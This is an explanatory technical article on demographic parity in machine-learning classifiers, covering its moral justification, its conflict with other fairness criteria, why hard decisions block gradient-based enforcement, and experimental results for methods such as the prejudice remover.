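# Statistical independence between predictions and sensitive attributes as a fairness criterion, and how to enforce it when the attribute is unobserved

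## Fairness defined as independence between predictions and a sensitive attribute

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions about people. A classifier, a program that assigns people to classes such as "approve" and "refuse", meets this criterion when its decisions are statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Every group then receives the favourable decision at the same rate. Computer scientists also call the criterion statistical parity, group fairness or independence, and have worked on ways to enforce it since the late 2000s.

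Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank with more mortgage applications than its staff can investigate. The bank trains a classifier on past loans to pick out the applicants who will probably repay on time, and staff investigate only those. The classifier's inputs (education, income category, marital status) are the features, X. The label, Y, is 1 if a past borrower repaid on time and 0 otherwise. From X the classifier computes a score, R, which is its estimate of the probability of repayment on time. The hard decision, Ŷ, is 1 if R exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The sensitive attribute, S, is the characteristic on which the decision should not depend. In this example, S is age group, with young workers as the disadvantaged group and experienced workers as the other.

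Demographic parity requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = young) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = experienced).

With two possible decisions, equal acceptance rates in both groups imply equal refusal rates, so Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, which means that Ŷ and S are independent. The parity gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes the natural extension to more than two classes or groups, in which each class must have the same selection rate in every group.

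Looser versions of the rule are in use. Under American hiring guidelines from 1978, an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate falls below four-fifths of another's. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe this rule of thumb as parity with some leeway, and note that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint. In the Netherlands, investigators compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to demographic parity, because the two shares are equal exactly when the selection rates are equal.

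### Two criteria that use the label

Demographic parity ignores the label Y. Separation, also known as equalized odds, requires Ŷ to be independent of S among people with the same label, so acceptance rates are equal across groups both for people who would repay and for people who would not. Sufficiency requires Y to be independent of S among people with the same score, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to the same repayment rate in every group.

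The mortgage example illustrates the conflict. Of 6,000 experienced applicants, 2,000 repay on time, and of 2,000 young applicants, 200 do. The base rates (the share of each group with a favourable label) are therefore 33% and 10%. Bargh and colleagues compare three classifiers. Each cell below gives the figure for experienced applicants first, then the figure for young applicants.

| Classifier | Accepted among those who repay | Accepted among those who do not | Accepted overall |
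|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

Classifier A meets both parity and separation, and it is useless, since it accepts good and bad payers at the same rate. B meets separation and has a parity gap of 9 points. C meets parity, at the price of accepting one in four young applicants who will not repay against one in ten experienced ones. No cleverer design escapes this. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times the acceptance rate among those who repay, plus the remainder times the acceptance rate among those who do not. If separation holds, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

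parity gap = (difference in base rates) × (acceptance rate of those who repay − acceptance rate of those who do not).

The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier cannot distinguish good payers from bad ones. Sufficiency is also incompatible with independence of the score when base rates differ, because together they would make S independent of the pair (R, Y), and therefore of Y.

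### Why deleting the attribute does not help

Withholding S from the classifier does not ensure that its predictions are independent of S, because other features carry the same information. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, mention zip code, language use and school grades as features from which an algorithm can partly infer a person's group. Features that are only weakly related to S can also identify it in combination. For example, a browsing history may contain hundreds of sites that one sex is very slightly more likely to visit, and together they identify sex quite well. A classifier trained to predict Y will use such a combination if it improves accuracy, even if nobody intended it to.

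Computer scientists call this the redlining effect, after the American lenders who excluded Black borrowers without mentioning race by refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, explain it by distinguishing conditional from unconditional independence. Deleting S gives conditional independence, meaning that the decision does not vary with the group among people with identical features. Parity requires unconditional independence, across the whole population. In their example, X is a number, the outcome is X plus random noise, and S is X plus separate, independent noise. When X is fixed, only the noise varies, so the outcome and S are independent. Across the population they are correlated because both depend on X. If X and the two noises have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5.

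Kamishima and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for first names more common among people of African descent brought up more adverts hinting at arrest records. The advert delivery system was optimising the rate at which users clicked, and nobody had programmed it to consider race.

### Independence as zero mutual information

Parity is a yes-or-no condition, and a classifier in training needs a quantity that it can reduce. One such quantity comes from information theory. The entropy of the decision measures, in bits, how uncertain it is:

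H(Ŷ) = − Σ P(ŷ) log₂ P(ŷ),

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. A decision as unpredictable as a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Ŷ|S) is the uncertainty left, on average, once the group is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Ŷ;S) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|S) = Σ P(ŷ,s) log₂ [ P(ŷ,s) / (P(ŷ) P(s)) ].

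If Ŷ and S are independent, the joint probability P(ŷ,s) equals the product P(ŷ)P(s), so every ratio in the sum is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the sum is 0. The sum measures how far the joint distribution is from the product of the separate distributions of Ŷ and S. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the joint distribution equals that product, so a sum of 0 also implies independence. A classifier therefore meets demographic parity exactly when I(Ŷ;S) = 0.

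If two groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, the parity gap is 0.2, and the ratio of the rates, 0.67, fails the four-fifths rule. Half of all applicants are accepted, so H(Ŷ) = 1 bit. Within each group, decisions split 60 to 40, so the entropy is about 0.971 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.029 bits.

That looks small for a gap that most people would find large, because mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. At 55% and 45%, the gap is half as big and the mutual information is a quarter as large, about 0.007 bits. The two measures are always zero together, but they don't always rank classifiers in the same order. Acceptance rates of 20% and 0% also differ by 0.2, yet their mutual information is about 0.108 bits, because an acceptance now reveals the group with certainty.

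Mutual information has one property that the rest of the subject leans on, the data processing inequality. It holds that processing cannot create information. If a classifier computes Ŷ from X alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then

I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(X;S),

and if it computes Ŷ by comparing the score with one threshold for everybody, then I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(R;S). A developer who makes the features or the score independent of S has thereby secured parity for every decision that depends on nothing else. The guarantee lapses if the bank sets a different threshold for each group, because S then enters the decision a second time.

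Independence of the score from the group is a stronger requirement than parity of the decisions, because it guarantees parity at every threshold. Suppose that half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of the other scores 0.6 and half 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 50% of each group, so the decisions satisfy parity even though each person's score identifies their group. A threshold of 0.7 still accepts 50% of the first group but nobody in the second.

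### The moral case

Independence requires equal acceptance rates across groups even when repayment rates differ. Kamishima and colleagues observe that this rests on an assumption that the training labels may be unfair or unreliable because earlier decisions went against the protected group. If past managers marked down good employees from one group, a classifier that accurately predicts those marks repeats the injustice, and a criterion like separation would not detect it because it takes the marks as its standard of merit. Independence does not use the marks, so an auditor can check it even where there are no trustworthy labels, which Bargh and colleagues regard as its chief practical advantage. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* describes independence as "non-conservative" because enforcing it often changes the existing distribution of outcomes.

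Of these works, Hertweck and colleagues treat the moral question most fully. They start from two worldviews described by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian in 2016. Under the first, "what you see is what you get", test scores and credit histories reflect real abilities, so group differences in them are real. Under the second, "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the abilities that matter, so measured differences are errors. Hertweck and colleagues think this leaves out an earlier step, in which people turn the potential they begin life with into actual abilities, under better or worse circumstances. A gap between groups can therefore arise either as abilities develop or when they are measured.

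They illustrate the two steps with a case from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, in which women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. The difference may come from measurement bias, if lenders quietly allowed men more delays and equally reliable borrowers ended up with different histories. Or it may come from a bias in life circumstances, if more women are single parents and really do find repayment harder. A woman has no control over either cause. It seems to follow that a lender should enforce independence if, and only if, the groups initially had equal potential and either faulty measurement or unjust circumstances produced the difference.

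Hertweck and colleagues then argue against this rule with two examples. In the first, injustice caused the difference between groups, but parity is still wrong. A painful congenital disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has pushed its members into polluted neighbourhoods. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraine. A perfect predictor of who needs the therapy selects the disadvantaged group more often. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to deny the cure to someone who needs it or cause migraines in someone who does not, which would benefit nobody. In the second example, rescue drones search a flooded region. Sending them to the dense city, where one group lives, would save the most lives but largely abandon the suburbs, where another group lives. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the suburban group has a claim to a more equal chance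 of rescue, even if no injustice led to that pattern of settlement. They concede that this example is less robust, and they would balance parity against the number of lives saved.

These cases suggest that whether parity is appropriate depends on how the decision affects the person who receives it, as well as on the history of the group difference. A job interview is good for nearly everyone who gets one. The benefit of credit is less certain, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) raises the question of whether it is acceptable to ignore that a loan might not benefit a person who cannot repay it. The argument for parity is therefore stronger for interviews and job adverts than for mortgages.

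### Objections and replies

The most serious objection concerns base rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro argued in 2016, in a passage that Baer and colleagues quote, that parity often "cripples the utility" of a classifier when the outcome is correlated with the sensitive attribute. Even a perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, then violates parity. In the mortgage example, it would accept 33% of one group and 10% of the other, and any correction would introduce errors. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) describes parity as a collectivist form of egalitarianism and gives the standard objections that it is not meritocratic and reduces efficiency.

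A related worry is that requiring complete independence rules out harmless differences. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) supposes that gender affects people's taste for thrills, which in turn affects whether they go bungee jumping. A system that predicts interest in bungee jumping from taste for thrills would fail the independence test, though it does not seem to wrong anyone.

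One reply is to weaken the criterion to conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates only among people who match on some legitimate characteristic, such as education. This helps with the bungee jumpers, but people can still dispute which characteristics are legitimate, and an employer who wants to exclude a group can demand qualifications that the job does not need and that the group seldom has. The other reply is to question the labels, because a classifier that matches Y perfectly reproduces any bias in Y. Bargh and colleagues find it realistic to treat repayment records as objective, but not past hiring decisions. That distinction seems right as a rule of thumb, although the lenient treatment of men in Binns's case shows how repayment records can become biased too. The base-rate objection is stronger when the label records an event than when it records someone's opinion.

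A second family of objections grants equal rates and points to what can go wrong inside a group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give three examples:

- A firm that wants to discriminate later can deliberately pick unqualified members of the protected group, whose poor performance then "justifies" excluding the rest.
- A firm can choose badly out of ignorance. If the most talented students go into engineering in one culture and into finance in another, an employer who looks for finance graduates everywhere gets the weaker candidates from the first culture at an equal rate.
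- An advertiser can show a product to the members of one group who are likely to want it and to the members of the other who are not. Exposure is equal and the response is not.

Hardt, Price and Srebro noted that the same failure can occur unintentionally when there is little training data about one group and the classifier's choices within that group are close to random. Ferrara (2026) adds in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two biases cancel in the overall rate while individuals are still treated differently.

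These arguments show that parity is not enough for fairness. They are weaker arguments against requiring parity along with something else, and Dwork and colleagues propose such a combination. They prefer the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, given an agreed measure of similarity. When two groups differ so much that this principle conflicts with parity, they keep parity and apply the principle strictly only within each group. Their method matches each member of the protected group with members of the other group, minimizing the total distance between matches while covering the whole of the other group, and gives the person the treatment of those matches. The strongest candidates in one group then receive roughly the same treatment as the strongest in the other, which rules out deliberately choosing the wrong people.

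They also show what can happen without parity. Suppose the protected group is 10% of the population, and a low-credit category contains 90% of its members and an equal number of other people. A lender can send everyone in that category an offensive advert and still treat similar people similarly. The advert drives away 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reexamined the arguments in the influential papers by Dwork and colleagues and by Hardt and colleagues, and judged the case against independence "rather weak". That verdict is fair for the objections about choices within a group. The base-rate objection still partly holds, because its strength depends on how far one trusts the labels, and no general argument can settle that for every dataset.

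### What the developer knows about S

Parity compares groups, so enforcing it requires some knowledge of who belongs to which group. A "missing" attribute can mean any of three quite different situations, though writers often treat them as the same, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

In the mildest case, the developer knows S for everyone in the training data, but the classifier is group-blind, meaning it does not receive S when it makes a decision. The developer can measure and penalize I(Ŷ;S) during training, but cannot give each group its own threshold afterwards.

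Sometimes the developer knows S only for some people, or only in another dataset. For example, a few thousand customers may have reported S in a survey, or a census may link surnames and addresses to race but contain no loan records. The developer can then predict S where it is unrecorded and use the prediction as a proxy, but any errors in the proxy affect the estimate of the parity gap.

In the hardest case, nobody has recorded S, often because of legal or privacy limits on asking. The parity gap still exists, since applicants still belong to groups, but the developer lacks the data to compute either the gap or a penalty on I(Ŷ;S).

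This definition leads to two disputes. The first is whether to enforce independence on the decisions themselves or on a substitute that is easier to train. Modern training adjusts a model in small steps, and a small step usually doesn't change a decision that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Many methods therefore penalise dependence in the score, or in a sampled label, imagined as drawn at random with probability R. Kamishima and colleagues object that this can leave the real decisions dependent on S, and argue that developers should target those decisions directly. The second dispute is whether to infer a missing attribute from proxies, use a training method that doesn't need it, or ask people for it.

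## Why a hard decision blocks gradient descent

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting numbers called weights. Each time, it calculates how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A developer who wants parity might simply add η × I(Ŷ;S) to the loss, where η is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. This fails because of the way acceptance rates depend on the weights. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, estimate the acceptance rate of group s as an average of zeros and ones:

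q_s(w) = (1/N_s) Σ 1[R_i(w) > t].

Here w stands for the weights, the sum runs over the N_s people in the group, R_i(w) is person i's score and t is the threshold. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The score varies smoothly with w, but the indicator stays constant until the score crosses the threshold, then jumps.

Suppose a model has one weight, b, and one feature, x. Its score is σ(x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model accepts an applicant when the score exceeds 0.5, which happens when x + b is positive. Four young applicants have x = −1, −0.3, 0.2 and 1.5. At b = 0 the model accepts two of them. As b increases, the acceptance rate stays at 50% until b passes 0.3, when it jumps to 75%. The derivative of the acceptance rate at b = 0 is therefore zero. The average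 score has a derivative of about 0.21 there, because every applicant's score rises a little when b does.

More weights don't change this, and neither do more classes, since an argmax switches only where two classes tie. Mutual information is a smooth function of the acceptance rates, but the chain rule multiplies its slope by theirs:

∂I/∂w = Σ (∂I/∂q_s) × (∂q_s/∂w) = Σ (∂I/∂q_s) × 0 = 0,

with the sum running over groups. The gradient of the total loss is then just the gradient of the prediction loss. Training proceeds exactly as if there were no penalty, and making η a thousand times larger makes no difference.

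The derivative doesn't exist at the jumps, but this matters less than the lack of a useful slope between them. Many functions in machine learning have isolated points without a derivative, and training lands exactly on such a point with probability zero, as *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a function made of linear pieces joined at edges. Unlike an acceptance rate, that function has useful slopes between its edges.

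More data doesn't help either, because gradient descent averages the derivatives of the individual terms, and each of those is zero no matter how many applicants there are. With a million applicants, the steps in a plot of the acceptance rate are so small that it looks like a smooth curve. The developer needs the slope of that curve, but averaging the derivatives still gives zero.

Accuracy has the same problem because a count of errors is also a step function. Developers avoid it by training on a smooth loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A natural counterpart for parity is to penalise dependence between the model's scores and the sensitive attribute.

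### Three mutual informations

Replacing the hard decision with the score changes what the penalty measures. Let Z be the sampled label, which is 1 with probability R and 0 otherwise. A developer could aim to bring any of these to zero:

- I(R;S), which is zero when the whole distribution of scores is the same in every group.
- I(Z;S), which is zero when the mean score is the same in every group, because P(Z = 1 | S = s) is the average of R over group s.
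- I(Ŷ;S), which is zero when the same share of every group scores above the threshold.

If the scores are fully independent of S and everyone faces the same threshold, the data processing inequality guarantees that I(Z;S) and I(Ŷ;S) are both zero. No such inequality connects I(Z;S) with I(Ŷ;S), and either can be zero when the other is not.

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3. The mean score is 0.6 in both groups, so I(Z;S) = 0. But with a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts all of group A and only half of group B. If the groups are the same size, 75% of applicants get a loan, and the entropy of the decision is 0.811 bits. The decision is certain in group A and 50/50 in group B, so its conditional entropy given S is 0.5 bits. The difference, I(Ŷ;S), is about 0.31 bits. The table adds two more cases, again with equal groups and a threshold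 of 0.5.

| Scores in group A | Scores in group B | I(R;S) | I(Z;S) | I(Ŷ;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.6 | half 0.9, half 0.3 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.31 bits |
| half 0.9, half 0.4 | half 0.6, half 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.07 bits | 0 |
| half 0.9, half 0.1 | half 0.6, half 0.4 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The parity gap can be close to 100 percentage points even when both groups have the same mean score. If everyone in group A scores 0.51, while 4% of group B score 0.99 and 96% score 0.49, both means are 0.51, but the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 96 percentage points.

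A penalty on mean scores falls by the same amount when one person's score rises from 0.30 to 0.35 as when another's rises from 0.48 to 0.53, but only the second change turns a refusal into an acceptance. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving scores that are far from the threshold.

I(Z;S) would be the right target for a bank that drew lots, giving an applicant with a score of 0.6 a 60% chance of a loan. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of ten fairness methods, point out that software can turn scores into decisions either by sampling or with a threshold, and that the scores may matter more than the decisions if a human official consults them before deciding. Whether to assess scores or decisions therefore depends on the use, and the choice affects the results a good deal. On American census data about public health insurance, they measured the largest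 gap between any group's rate and the overall rate, as a proportion of the overall rate. For an ordinary classifier and a two-way grouping, the gap was 4.6% for average scores and 11% for hard decisions. One method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, matched the ordinary classifier's accuracy of 78.8% on hard decisions, but its scores had an AUROC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of about 69.5%, against 81.2% for the ordinary classifier.

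*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* adds a final layer to a neural network that adjusts its outputs to guarantee that the groups' averages differ by no more than a set tolerance, which was 0.01 in an experiment on loans to small businesses. The indicator function in demographic parity would make the layer non-differentiable, so the paper constrains averages instead, and its guarantee doesn't extend to acceptance rates.

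### The prejudice remover

The prejudice remover is an early penalty of this kind, and its inventors later worked out what was wrong with it. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added it to logistic regression, a model whose score is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the features. They fitted a separate set of weights for each group, so the classifier needs S when it makes a decision. Training minimises

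−(log-likelihood) + η × R_PR + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The first term rewards accurate probabilities, and the last keeps the weights from growing too large. The middle one is the prejudice remover:

R_PR = Σ_i Σ_y P(y | x_i, s_i) ln [ P̂(y | s_i) / P̂(y) ].

P̂(1 | s) is the average score in group s, and P̂(1) is the average score overall. Collecting the terms by group shows that R_PR is the number of people multiplied by I(Z;S), in natural logarithms. In earlier work, Kamishima and colleagues used the score of each group's average applicant instead of the group's average score. This was quicker to compute but a poor approximation, as expected for a curved function like the sigmoid. The version with average scores is differentiable, and they minimised it with the conjugate gradient method, which is related to gradient descent and also uses derivatives.

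They tested it on the Adult data, 16,281 records from an American census. The task is to predict whether a person has a high income, and S is sex. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women have a high income. Normalised mutual information, in the table below, is I(Ŷ;S) divided by √(H(Ŷ)H(S)), so it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Classifier (2012) | Accuracy | Normalised mutual information | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
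| Logistic regression without S | 85.0% | 0.049 | 18.4 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 0.042 | 14.3 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 0.024 | 5.0 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 0.017 | 1.0 point |

At η = 30 the prejudice remover's gap was probably only one point because it accepted hardly anyone. Only about 24% of the people in the data have high incomes, so a classifier that gave everyone the unfavourable class would be right about 76% of the time, and the prejudice remover was barely more accurate than that. The normalised mutual information supports this explanation. It fell by only two thirds, whereas if the gap had closed at a steady acceptance rate, it would have fallen roughly with the square of the gap, by more than 99%. Acceptance rates of about 1% for men and almost zero for women would produce both figures in the last row.

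The penalty can work better than this. In a synthetic test, Kamishima and colleagues gave the classifier two features built from the same random number, ε. The first was ε itself, and the second was ε + 1 in one group and ε − 1 in the other, so it carried information about S. Without the penalty, both features received weights of about 11. With η = 150, the weights were about 55 on the first and −53 on the second in one group, and 56 and −54 in the other. The arithmetic suggests that the two features nearly cancel, although Kamishima and colleagues took the weights as a sign that the classifier was learning to ignore the second feature. Together with the constant terms, the features leave sums of roughly 2.3ε − 0.6 in one group and 2.0ε − 0.5 in the other. The scores then have almost the same distribution in both groups, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts about 40% of each. Penalizing I(Z;S)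 therefore also brought I(R;S) close to zero here, which produced parity. The penalty doesn't guarantee this result, and above η = 200 the results became unstable because the objective has many local minima (points where every small step makes things worse, though better solutions exist further away).

### Model-based and actual independence

An older method, Calders and Verwer's 2010 classifier, beat the prejudice remover on the Adult data, with a parity gap of 0.2 points and an accuracy of 81.3%. It starts from naive Bayes, a simple model of how the features are distributed within each class, and adjusts the model in small steps, counting the actual decisions after each one, until the gap disappears.

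Kamishima and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the counting explained its success. They distinguished model-based independence, where the group is independent of labels drawn at random from the model's probability distribution, from actual independence, where the group is independent of the decisions the classifier makes about real people.

Independence inside the model may not hold for real applicants, for two reasons. One is model bias. Naive Bayes assumes a distribution for the features, and if that assumption is wrong, independence inside the model doesn't carry over to real applicants. Kamishima and colleagues built a naive Bayes classifier in which label and group were independent by construction and tested it on Dutch census data. The parity gap was 34.6 points, more than twice the 15.9 points of ordinary naive Bayes without S.

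The other reason is the decision rule, which assigns the most probable class instead of drawing one at random. The rule can do damage even when every score is exactly right, as a small model in the same paper illustrates. One group is 10% of the population and the other is 90%, and the classifier sees the group and a single yes-or-no feature. In the smaller group, 50% of people with a favourable label have the feature, against 20% of the rest. In the larger group the figures are 40% and 30%. Kamishima and colleagues let the base rate vary while keeping it equal in both groups. Suppose it is 40%. Bayes' rule then gives these scores:

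| | Score with the feature | Score without it | Mean score | Accepted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 32% |
| Larger group | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0% |

The base rates are equal, the mean scores are equal and each score is the true probability, yet the classifier accepts a third of the smaller group and none of the other. The feature predicts the outcome better in the smaller group, so that group's scores spread further from 0.4 and some cross the threshold. Groups commonly differ in how well the available features predict the outcome, so this problem shouldn't be rare.

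Logistic regression doesn't model the distribution of features, and the prejudice remover averages scores over real people. Any difference between model-based and actual independence therefore comes from the decision rule, not from model bias. This means the prejudice remover isolates the effect of the hard decision fairly well.

### Penalising the hard decisions directly

For that test, Kamishima and colleagues replaced the average scores in R_PR with the acceptance rates of the hard decisions, which makes the penalty a multiple of I(Ŷ;S) but leaves it without a usable gradient. They minimised it with Powell's method, which changes the weights along one direction at a time and compares the objective's values at separate points. Because these points are some distance apart, the search can cross jumps in the acceptance rates and detect the resulting changes in the objective.

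They compared the two versions on 15,696 Adult records and 60,420 Dutch census records, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-income occupation and S is again sex. The favourable label appears in 23.5% of the Adult records and 47.6% of the Dutch ones.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Normalised mutual information | Parity gap | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no penalty | 86.2% | 0.045 | 17.2 points | 18.5% |
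| Adult, penalty on average scores | 81.4% | 0.026 | 5.6 points | 5.0% |
| Adult, penalty on hard decisions | 82.8% | 0.00007 | 0.8 points | 24.1% |
| Dutch, no penalty | 81.9% | 0.022 | 17.1 points | 42.2% |
| Dutch, penalty on average scores | 79.0% | 0.023 | 16.1 points | 32.0% |
| Dutch, penalty on hard decisions | 71.6% | 0.0000005 | 0.1 points | 63.5% |

On the Dutch data, the original penalty lowered accuracy by three points and narrowed the parity gap by only one. The normalised mutual information rose slightly.

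On the Adult data the gap did shrink by two thirds, but mostly because the classifier accepted far fewer people. If women make up a third of the records, as they did in the 2012 data, the figures imply that the classifier without a penalty accepted about 24% of men and 7% of women, and the one with the original penalty accepted about 7% and 1%. The women's rate fell from roughly 0.29 of the men's rate to 0.18, so the penalty made the disparity worse by the four-fifths rule. Acceptances probably fell because the penalty pulled everyone's score towards the overall average of about 0.24, leaving few people above 0.5.

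The modified version, which penalises hard decisions, nearly eliminated the gap on both datasets and was also more accurate than the original on Adult. Kamishima and colleagues used η = 30 for the original and η = 10,000 for the modified version, so the table doesn't compare them at the same penalty strength. But a stronger penalty could not have fixed the original, because above η = 100 it put everybody in one class.

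The new version did worse on the Dutch data, where its accuracy fell by ten points, or 12.5% in relative terms, and it accepted 63.5% of people when only 47.6% had the favourable label. In the same experiments, logistic regression with adjusted thresholds for each group had an equally small gap and an accuracy of 77.8%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the search, which settled on a poor solution, rather than from parity itself. Powell's method can handle the few dozen weights of a logistic regression, though evidently not always well, but it would be unworkable for a neural network with millions. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledged that the discrete decisions made good weights hard to find, and suggested approximations as a remedy.

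Accuracy on census data measures how well a classifier reproduces labels that may be unfair, so Kamishima and colleagues also generated artificial data in which they knew the fair labels. They trained the classifiers only on unfair labels, which depended partly on features linked to S, and averaged the results over 100 datasets. The original penalty recovered the fair labels with 92.0% accuracy and left a gap of 3.3 points. The version on hard decisions had 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 2.0 points, while plain logistic regression had 89.4% accuracy and a gap of 18.9 points. The case for penalising hard decisions is therefore strong if the goal is parity, but the resulting decisions are not necessarily better in other ways.

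The original version of the prejudice remover is still distributed in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the documentation of popular fairness toolkits, including AIF360, and could not find a statement of which fairness criterion the prejudice remover enforces. A developer who chooses it may reasonably expect equal acceptance rates, and should measure the gap in the hard decisions before relying on it.

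### A hard penalty in clustering

A recent clustering experiment shows that discrete decisions can cause problems even when the algorithm doesn't use their gradient. Clustering sorts people into groups with similar features, without using labels. In *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to make a person's cluster independent of sensitive attributes such as sex, race and age in combination. They added a penalty on the dependence between clusters and attributes to K-means, which alternates between assigning people to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members.

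In the hard version, each person belongs to exactly one cluster. The algorithm finds the pattern of imbalance that currently contributes most to the penalty, then reassigns each person to the cluster with the lowest sum of distance and penalty. This step has an exact formula, so the zero gradient isn't an obstacle. But many people can switch clusters at once, which changes the worst imbalance, and the next round then reassigns people based on the new one. On the Adult data, the loss oscillated and never converged, and Lee and colleagues saw no clear improvement in fairness when they strengthened the penalty.

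In the relaxed version, each person has a probability of belonging to each cluster, and gradient descent adjusts those probabilities in small steps. Lee and colleagues then placed everyone in their most probable cluster and measured fairness on these hard assignments. Their measure is the largest imbalance in any subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's size, and it is zero when the assignments are independent of the sensitive attributes.

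| Dataset | Fairness gap, hard penalty | Fairness gap, relaxed penalty | Clustering cost, hard penalty | Clustering cost, relaxed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1046 | 0.0002 | 1.70 | 2.52 |
| Dutch census | 0.0888 | 0.0001 | 2.85 | 3.94 |
| Online comments | 0.0711 | 0.0012 | 625 | 658 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0877 | 0.0001 | 1.52 | 1.83 |

Improving fairness made the clusters on Adult 48% looser by the K-means measure. Still, the relaxed penalty worked as the developer intended and the hard one did not, which seems to be the reverse of the result with the prejudice remover.

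As training went on, each person's highest cluster probability moved close to 1, which probably explains the clustering result because it made the sampled and hard assignments nearly the same. K-means encourages this because, for fixed centres and ignoring the penalty, putting all of a person's probability on the nearest centre minimises its objective. A credit classifier's score, by contrast, estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. For many applicants that probability is somewhere in the middle, where equal average scores are a poor guide to who gets accepted. The clustering result therefore supports relaxing a hard decision when the relaxed values end up near 0 or 1, but it is much weaker evidence for doing so with credit scores.

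## Penalising dependence in the classifier's scores

The prejudice remover equalises the groups' average scores, but groups with equal averages can still receive very unequal decisions. One response is to keep training on scores but require the whole distribution of R to be the same in every group. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this condition strong demographic parity, because it ensures parity at every threshold.

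Independence in the scores themselves matters to a bank that raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 when money is short, because a model trained for parity only at 0.5 may have to be retrained. It also matters when a lender uses the score to set an interest rate. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studied separation rather than parity and found on celebrity photographs that several methods looked competitive only after thresholding. Their underlying probabilities still depended on the attribute.

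One way to measure departure from strong parity is to average the parity gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average equals the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves. If half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of the other group scores 0.6 and half 0.4, the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is zero but the average gap is 30 percentage points.

Penalties on scores also work well with several attributes at once. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) combines attributes such as sex and race into one attribute with a value for each combination. In its example, which uses imaginary races, an employer favours orange men and green women. Suppose that the employer hires all of them and nobody else, and that the four groups are equally large. Half of each sex and half of each race get jobs, so the decision is independent of sex and independent of race, but its mutual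 information with the pair is 1 bit. A decision that is independent of the combination is also independent of each attribute, since dropping an attribute cannot add information.

### Measures that compare averages

The simplest dependence measure is covariance:

Cov(R,S) = E[RS] − E[R] E[S],

where E is the average over the population. With two groups coded 0 and 1, it equals p(1−p) times the difference in their average scores, where p is the share of group 1. Zero covariance therefore guarantees equal averages and nothing more. With three groups it doesn't guarantee even that. If equally large groups coded 0, 1 and 2 have average scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, the covariance is zero.

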